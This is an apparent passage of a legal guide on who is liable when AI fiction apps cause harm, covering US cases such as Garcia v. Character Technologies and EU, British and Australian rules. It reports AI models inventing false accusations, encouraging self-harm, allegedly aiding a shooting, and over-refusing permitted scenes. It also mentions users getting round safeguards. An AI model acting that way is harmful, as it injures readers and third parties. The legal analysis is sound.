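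The law professor Eugene Volokh wrote in 2023 that protecting AI companies from libel claims would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". In the example of the invented arson conviction, the user never made the accusation, so the neighbour might have nobody to sue if the developer and provider were both immune. In a podcast about Starbuck's case, Volokh and Bambauer (2026) still held that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

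Jess Miers, now also a law professor, took the opposite position while working for a technology trade group. Miers argued that users should be responsible for a model's output because it depends entirely on what they ask for. Two federal trial court rulings offer some support for this view. They protected search engines from claims over automatically suggested search terms because the suggestions reflected what other people had written.

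Miers has since concluded that chatbots express their makers' editorial choices, which makes the companies at least partial creators of the output. But Miers says it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it had reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately got around them. Miers favours a new immunity designed for generative AI.

Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent. That describes an interactive story well, but it doesn't settle who should be liable for a false statement in the story. A user who plans the plot may contribute as much to the story as the model does, but that doesn't make the user equally responsible for a falsehood the model adds.

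The digital rights group EFF argues in *Generative AI and Section 230* that a company should be protected from liability for harmful content if the user supplied it or the AI only gathered it from existing sources, but not if the AI fabricated it. When content mixes these sources, EFF wants courts to decide case by case before Congress writes a new rule.

This is the most sensible approach for fiction apps, but it gives them little protection for text the model writes. People use these apps because they produce new sentences. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch gave poetry as an example of AI output that goes beyond selecting or analysing other people's content and so would not qualify for protection. Developers should expect Section 230 to protect them for what users write but not for what the model adds.

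Without immunity, the court still has to decide which company is liable. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Nover that liability generally falls on the company that deploys the technology. That company may have a claim against the model's maker, depending partly on how much it changed the model. For most fiction apps, the developer would therefore be the first target, and its contract with the provider might also require it to cover the provider's costs.

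### When a model is part of a defective product

An injured reader may have a better chance with product liability. Under strict product liability, the maker of an unreasonably dangerous product can be liable even if it wasn't careless, as long as the defect caused the injury. A claim about a product's design also doesn't depend on treating the company as the publisher of someone else's words.

The maker of a component can be liable in two ways. First, the component may be defective and cause the harm, as when a brake cracks in normal use. Second, the component may be sound, but its maker substantially participates in fitting it into a product, and the combination is defective. For example, a brake maker could be liable if it helped design a heavy truck around brakes suited to a small car.

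A supplier doesn't face the second kind of liability just because it sold a part and knew its purpose. A Florida court found that working with a carmaker on a car's seats did not by itself amount to substantial participation in the car's design. Most components are meant to go into something else, so a looser rule would make nearly every supplier responsible for the finished products that contain its parts.

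In a fiction app, a model that encouraged self-harm regardless of the system prompt might be a defective component, while one that behaved well in ordinary use but badly as a devoted companion over several months might not be. The provider of the second model could still be liable if it had helped the developer design that companion.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The main American ruling on this subject concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent about ten months talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

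Google did not run the app. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), summarised what Garcia alleged about its role:

- The founders had developed LaMDA, an earlier language model, while working at Google. Google refused to release it to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies.
- Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into such a model's words.
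- The founders left in November 2021. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google".
- From May 2023, Google supplied the specialised computing that the app needed, in exchange for a note that could convert into shares.
- In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's model, and rehired the founders.

Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025. On the component claim, Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing. Conway held that this much involvement, if true, could amount to substantial participation. She also held that it would not be enough if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public.

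Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character.AI's wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it, and an ordinary business service doesn't count as substantial help. Conway found the allegations sufficient because Google had internal research on the dangers and had adapted its services to Character.AI's needs.

Character.AI argued that its app was not a product. Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or expressions as products, since otherwise a publisher could be strictly liable for a dangerous idea in a book. *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) explains that Judge Conway distinguished the app's design from the ideas expressed in it. Garcia could bring product claims over design defects, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content,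 and characters with human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

Eric Goldman calls this distinction illusory in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because one can't discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The distinction works fairly well for a missing age check, which has nothing to do with any particular story, but badly for a system prompt that tells the model never to break character. That instruction is part of the app's design, but it also determines what the characters say to a reader in distress.

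Conway was ruling on the pleadings, so she had to accept Garcia's allegations as true. A Google spokesperson told Law360 that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The case settled in January 2026, before any court decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused the death or whether Google had supplied a component.

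### Could every model provider become liable?

Goldman worries that anyone who supplies a model for someone else's app could be strictly liable for any harm the app causes under Conway's reasoning. Providers might then stop selling access to their models and offer only their own products. Independent fiction apps would lose their suppliers, and the few companies that can afford to train large models would gain even more power.

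Google allegedly did much more than an ordinary supplier. It had employed the founders while they built the earlier model, knew about the dangers, and adapted its computing service to this customer. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, emphasises both Google's significant help and its actual knowledge. Conway's remark about publicly available technology suggests that Meta would not be liable simply because a stranger downloaded one of its models.

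This reply only partly answers Goldman's worry, because it covers only providers that help design the app. A provider can also be liable for a defective model, however little the provider knows about its customers. The court in *Garcia* did not decide what makes a language model defective. Every model sometimes writes something harmful, so if that alone made a model defective, Goldman's fear would be justified. A court could instead use a narrower test, under which a model is defective only if the provider left out a reasonable safeguard that would have prevented the injury.

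What counts as substantial participation is also unclear. A provider that sells the same hosted model to 500 apps has a good case that it is an ordinary supplier, even though none of the apps could work without the model. OpenAI was more closely involved with Latitude in 2020, when the two companies worked together on fine-tuning a model for AI Dungeon. Under the car-seat decision, OpenAI could argue that it had only helped adapt the component. That argument would be weaker if OpenAI had also helped design the game's characters or decide which safeguards to leave out.

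A rule that penalizes providers for being involved in an app also penalizes them for reviewing its system prompt or helping its developer respond to readers in distress. Courts should distinguish help that makes the product more dangerous from help that makes it safer. Otherwise providers will have a reason to know as little as possible about the apps they supply.

### Is a model's story protected speech?

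The defendants in *Garcia* argued mainly that the First Amendment barred the claims because it protects users' right to receive speech. Conway let them assert that right, comparing Character.AI to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend customers' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech.

The defendants had compared the chats to video games and social media, which courts have protected. Conway said they had not explained how the chats were similar. Goldman finds Conway's objection baffling, because a series of words is speech by definition. He thinks the real difficulty is deciding whose speech it is.

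A fiction app is more like a video game than a general chatbot is. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects video games, partly because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with an invented world. A text adventure uses all of these. It would be strange if the Constitution protected a player's adventure when a novelist wrote the dialogue in advance but not when a model wrote it in response to the player.

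If courts treat the output as protected speech, many injury claims would fail. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that plaintiffs would generally have to meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. But the protection doesn't cover obscenity, and it allows some defamation claims, so the neighbour could still sue.

Companies may find it hard to use both the Section 230 and free speech defences, because claiming Section 230 protection means saying that the words came from someone else, which weakens any claim that they are the company's own speech. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts: Part Deux* (2026) warns that a company could lose both protections, citing an August 2026 ruling that certain social media feeds were not the platforms' protected expression. Those feeds selected other people's posts, so the ruling is weak evidence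 of how courts would treat original fiction. A company can partly avoid the conflict by relying on readers' right to receive stories, as Character.AI did.

OpenAI faces the same dispute in another Florida case. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has asked a federal court to reject a First Amendment defence. A ruling about practical help with a real attack might not settle how courts should treat fiction, where the words usually have no use outside the story.

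### When the liable company cannot pay

Suppose a jury awards an injured reader's family $3 million and holds the developer 60% responsible and the provider 40%. The developer has only $400,000 and no insurance. If each company owes only its own share, as is generally the rule in Florida, the provider pays $1.2 million and the family receives $1.6 million in total. If the family may collect the whole award from either company, the provider pays the remaining $2.6 million. If the provider isn't liable, the family gets $400,000.

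Character.AI's bankruptcy filing on October 12, 2026 shows that even a well-known developer can run out of money. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposed selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, to the extent the law allows. A buyer on those terms generally doesn't take on the old company's debts, so people with claims have to seek payment alongside other creditors from the sale money and whatever else the company has left.

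The auction took place on December 1. According to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company called Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney bid a further $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

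The bids total less than 2% of what Google agreed to pay for its licence in 2024. Garcia and several other families had settled before the bankruptcy. Someone who sued now would have much more reason to pursue Google, and whether they received anything substantial could depend on how a court viewed the component claim.

The provider's wealth is not a good reason to hold it liable for a fault it had no part in. But if the provider contributed to the harm, the developer's bankruptcy shouldn't leave the victim to bear most of the loss. Requiring small developers to carry insurance would help in both situations, though the premiums might keep some of them out of the market.

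The bankruptcy also made it possible for a buyer to acquire users' private chats. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI says it will transfer adult users' chat histories to the new owner so that the service can continue, but will not transfer under-18 accounts or their associated data. A fiction app's developer should decide in advance what would happen to private stories in a bankruptcy, and delete what it doesn't need while it still controls them.

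### California's AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the model invented the neighbour's arson conviction, neither the app developer nor the model provider could use that defence.

AB 316 does not specify how to divide the blame between the companies. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The provider could therefore blame the developer's system prompt, while the developer could blame how the provider trained the model. AB 316 also cannot remove any protection Section 230 gives, because federal law overrides conflicting state law.

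As introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, the AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would avoid much of the argument in *Garcia* about whether an app is a product. People could sue an AI system's developer over an unreasonably dangerous defect, careless design or a failure to warn. A "deployer" would face similar liability if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it.

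For a fiction app, the model provider would normally be the "developer" under the bill and the app's maker the "deployer". But the app's maker might be both, because it has also designed an AI product. A system prompt that only sets a story in a lighthouse would probably not be a substantial modification, but one that tells the model to ignore signs of distress might be, even though it doesn't change the model's training.

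The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which could make some caps and waivers in providers' contracts unenforceable. Congress could change the bill before passing it, so companies should check the current text. Even if the bill passed unchanged, a court might have to decide whether the First Amendment allows strict liability for a story.

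## Checking the duties set by European, British and Australian law

The European Union's AI Act gives the model provider and the app's developer separate duties, and the EU's new product liability rules count software as a product. American courts are still debating both issues. Britain and Australia have concentrated on what online services show their users, especially children.

### What the AI Act asks of each company

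The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products, while a system is something people use, such as a chatbot or a story app. OpenAI provides both, because it sells ChatGPT as well as access to its models. The example app's developer provides only a system, which it puts on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it doesn't matter where the provider is based, so the Act covers a developer in Utah who offers the app in Europe.

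A developer doesn't become a model provider by writing a system prompt, but might by retraining the model. Williams and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act allows for models "modified or fine-tuned into new models", though the EU's AI Office expected very few developers to be affected. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. Fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand stories would use far less than that.

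Article 53 requires the model provider to give companies that plan to build on its model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The required minimum includes the tasks the model is meant for, its usage policy, the longest input it accepts, instructions for connecting it, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider may still protect trade secrets. These duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

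The list omits information a fiction developer would want, such as how often the model refuses permitted love scenes and how many violations the provider's filter misses in fiction. A developer could argue that a model's "limitations" include losing track of characters' ages by the fortieth turn, but a provider could meet the list's minimum requirements without testing for this.

Many open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duty if their licence is free and open. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk". Sadeddine and colleagues explain that the Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer who runs a smaller open model, and so has the most safety work to do, may get only the information the model's maker chose to publish.

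The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but did not change Article 53. It added a stronger duty to share known failure modes and give technical access for testing, but only when someone turns an existing AI system into one the Act classes as high-risk, for instance by adapting it to screen job applicants. A fiction app would not normally be high-risk, so its developer has to ask for this information and access in the contract.

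Model providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Fan writers who want to know whether a model was trained on their stories have few other sources of information. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, examined 40 laws, rulings and policy documents and found none that created a general duty to acknowledge authors whose work trained a model.

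### Telling readers that a machine wrote the story

Article 50 of the Act, in force since August 2, 2026, requires the app's developer to ensure that the app tells users they are dealing with an AI and marks the text it generates so that software can recognise it as AI-generated.

The first duty has an exception for cases where it is obvious that the user is interacting with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of characters in a single-player game, provided that every user, including vulnerable ones, would realise that no other person could be taking part. The guidelines aren't binding, and the exception they describe is otherwise narrow for apps open to the general public. A notice takes one line, so a developer gains almost nothing by relying on the exception.

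The notice has to appear in the app by the first interaction, not just in the terms of service. One notice is usually enough, but under the guidelines, the app should also remind users where they may become emotionally attached, as with AI companions. It should also disclose that it uses AI whenever a user asks what they are talking to. This is another reason not to tell a model never to break character. In a ghost story, "Are you real?" may be a question for the ghost, but if the user seems to be asking in earnest, the model has to answer truthfully.

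Marking text is harder. One method is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words, but a developer using a hosted model usually can't add one while the model writes. The developer can attach hidden data to an exported file, but that data is lost when the user pastes the story elsewhere. The developer can also keep a digital fingerprint of each passage and offer a tool that checks text for matches, though heavy editing will prevent a match. The Act requires only what is technically feasible, taking cost into account.

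The model provider could add one watermark for all 500 apps that use its model. But Article 50 applies to systems, and the guidelines merely encourage companies that supply only the model to mark its output. The developer may rely on the provider's mark but remains responsible if it doesn't work. The duty therefore falls on the company that would probably find it more expensive. A developer should ask the provider to include marking and a detection tool in the contract.

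Apps on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 of that year to start marking text. The guidelines may exempt live content that nobody records, but a fiction app normally saves its stories. For a small company, the maximum fine is the lower of €15 million and 3% of annual worldwide turnover. If the example app earns $500,000 a month, its maximum fine is about $180,000.

### The lighter rule for fiction

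The Act also requires visible labels on deep fakes, with a lighter rule for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. Neither rule applies to written stories, because deep fakes are images, audio or video. A separate labelling rule for text covers only text published to inform people about matters of public interest, and the guidelines list AI-generated fantasy novels among the texts it doesn't cover.

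The lighter rule matters once the app illustrates its stories. A picture of a dragon over the harbour is too unrealistic to be a deep fake, but a lifelike picture of the real mayor taking a bribe could be one. In an obvious satire, that picture would still need a label, but the label can be discreet enough not to spoil the work. The mayor also keeps any rights under privacy and other laws.

Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* notes that the Commission interprets the fictional categories strictly. A work that mixes informational and fictional content needs the full label. A picture that is clearly satirical in a story might look like news when it appears alone in the library's search results, so the app should attach the label to the picture itself.

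This labelling duty falls on whoever uses the AI professionally. It covers a user who regularly sells illustrated stories but not one who illustrates a story for fun. A library that only hosts the pictures has no labelling duty under the Act, but the European Commission encourages hosts to preserve existing labels.

A stricter European Union rule took effect on December 2, banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems that lack adequate safeguards where such output is foreseeable and repeatable. The second category could include an ordinary app that adds an image generator and leaves its filters off. A text-only app is probably outside the ban, because the definition of child sexual abuse material comes from a 2011 directive that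 mainly concerns visual material and live performances. The ban may, however, cover an app that reads love scenes aloud in a real person's cloned voice without that person's consent.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states have to write it into national law by then. The 1985 directive, which didn't mention software, still covers apps launched earlier unless the developer later changes them substantially. Replacing the story model could be such a change if it created a new danger or made an existing one worse.

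The directive treats software as a product even if it runs in the cloud. Digital services that a product needs in order to work count as components, which describes a hosted model well. The maker of a defective component is strictly liable if the component made the whole product defective. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but people may dispute whether a large company's free release of a model is commercial.

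Only some harms count:

- death and physical injury
- medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work
- loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work.

A reader could therefore claim for diagnosed depression, but not for merely being upset. A hobbyist could claim the cost of restoring a manuscript that the app destroyed, but a professional novelist could not. The directive doesn't cover damage to reputation, so the neighbour accused of arson would have to use national defamation law.

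The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules could help a family that can't inspect the model.

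Developers will probably reply that a story is information, not a product. The directive's preamble excludes the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a bad health tip did not make a newspaper defective. A reader had followed the printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A claimant against a fiction app would have a stronger case blaming a missing crisis check than the words of the story. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction in *Garcia*, but European courts have yet to decide how it applies to generated text.

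### Who pays a €1 million award?

Suppose a court awards an injured reader €1 million and finds that the supplier's model was a defective component. The app's developer is insolvent and can pay its creditors 5 cents for each euro it owes. Because the companies are jointly liable, the reader can collect the full €1 million from the supplier, which Florida's general rule wouldn't allow.

The supplier can then seek a contribution from the developer under national law. If the developer was 60% responsible for a €1 million liability, the supplier has a claim for €600,000. If the developer is insolvent and the supplier receives only €30,000, the supplier bears €970,000, compared with €400,000 had the developer been solvent.

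The result changes if the fault lay in the app's design, because a component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's maker. If a sound model failed only because the system prompt told it to ignore signs of distress, the supplier might owe nothing and the reader would get €50,000 from the insolvent developer. Both companies should therefore keep a dated copy of every system prompt.

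The directive lets the maker of a finished product agree not to seek a contribution from a very small software supplier. That could protect a two-person company that sells a filter to a large app, but not a small app from a large model provider, the more common situation in AI fiction.

### When a fiction app is a host

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores material at a user's request isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. If a user types a false accusation and publishes it in the example app's library, the developer can claim this protection until someone complains.

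This protection is much harder to claim if the model invented the accusation. It covers information that users provide, and the Act's preamble excludes information that comes from the service itself. The developer could argue that the user provided the whole story by choosing to publish it. That argument is plausible if the user edited every page, but weak if they published the story without reading it. Labelling the story as AI-generated does not protect the developer either, since the European Commission says that a label does not affect whether content is illegal.

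As a host, the developer must let anyone report illegal content, give reasons when it removes or restricts a user's material, and tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If the app has a public library, it is also an online platform and has further duties on appeals and protecting minors. Most of these extra duties don't apply to companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover. The model's supplier probably isn't a host for these stories, because it keeps logs for its own purposes rather than at users' request.

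### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly covers search engines and services on which users can see what other users have posted. Ofcom, the regulator, treats AI-generated text that users share like any other post, so the example app's library brings the app under the Act. In 2025 Ofcom explained that the Act didn't cover a chatbot if users could talk only to the chatbot and it neither searched several websites nor produced pornography. A story app without a library could therefore fall outside the Act.

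In February 2026, the government announced it would close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. It planned to do this through the Crime and Policing Bill, which would let ministers extend the Act by regulation. The developer of a private story app should therefore check which regulations are in force before launch, because the 2023 Act alone could be misleading.

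The Act's special rules on pornography exclude text-only material, so a written love scene doesn't trigger the strict age check that an explicit picture would. Text that encourages suicide or self-harm has no such exemption, and services that children are likely to use must keep it away from them. A developer can't assume that an app has no child users just because its terms restrict it to adults. Under the Act, a company may conclude that children can't get in only if it verifies or estimates users' ages effectively, and asking users to type a date of birth isn't enough.

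These duties fall on the company that controls who can use the service, which is the app's developer. The supplier of a hosted model doesn't have these duties for the example app unless it also controls access. The Crime and Policing Bill applies more directly to model makers, through a new offence that Williams and colleagues describe as covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. That offence concerns images, so it wouldn't apply to a model that only produces text.

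### Australia's codes and standards

Under Australia's Online Safety Act, the eSafety Commissioner enforces detailed codes and standards for different industries. A standard in force since December 2024 covers the most serious material, including child sexual exploitation and terrorism. It applies to generative AI services as well as ordinary websites, and "material" includes text, so text-only apps aren't exempt.

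Further codes took effect in March 2026 to protect children from pornography, extreme violence and material that promotes self-harm. They cover AI companion chatbots, including sexually explicit conversations with them, and require the riskier services to check users' ages. So a written scene may require an age check in Australia even if it doesn't in Britain. A character-chat app is more likely to face this duty than a tool for editing manuscripts. In October 2025, the Commissioner sent legal notices to several companion services, including Character.AI and Chub AI, asking how they protected children.

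The 2024 standard also sets duties for sites that distribute models for download, which could matter to a site offering an open-weight storytelling model. A company that supplies a trained model for other businesses to build into their products generally falls into a category with lighter duties. Australian law therefore still places most of the responsibility on the service that the public uses.

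### The example app in three markets

| | European Union | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the law covers the app | The developer offers an AI system under its own name | Users can read each other's stories in the library | The app generates material for people in Australia |
| Duties of the hosted model's supplier | Documentation, a copyright policy and a training-data summary | None under the Online Safety Act for this app | Lighter duties for suppliers to businesses |
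| Written sex scene between adults | The AI Act doesn't forbid it | Outside the pornography rules if it is only text | May require an age check, especially in companion chat |
| Claim against the supplier for an injury | Possible under the new directive if the model was defective | Uncertain, because the 1987 product liability law was written for physical goods | Consumer law covers software, but its application to a hosted model is less clear |
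| Maximum fine for the app | About $180,000 for breaking the transparency rules | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | A$49.5 million |

Of the three, European Union law requires the most from the supplier, but mainly documents. None of them requires a text model's supplier to check each of the example app's stories, so the developer still has to arrange that in the contract.

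A developer who wants to sell in all three markets could follow the strictest rule on each point. The app would check every user's age, as Australia may require, show the European AI notice, and accept complaints from anyone. The age checks, at $25,000, would probably cost less than running a separate version of the app for each country.

The supplier faces the greatest financial risk in Europe, where it could have to pay the whole award if a small developer fails. It therefore has good reason to test its model in long, emotional stories before selling to a companion app there.
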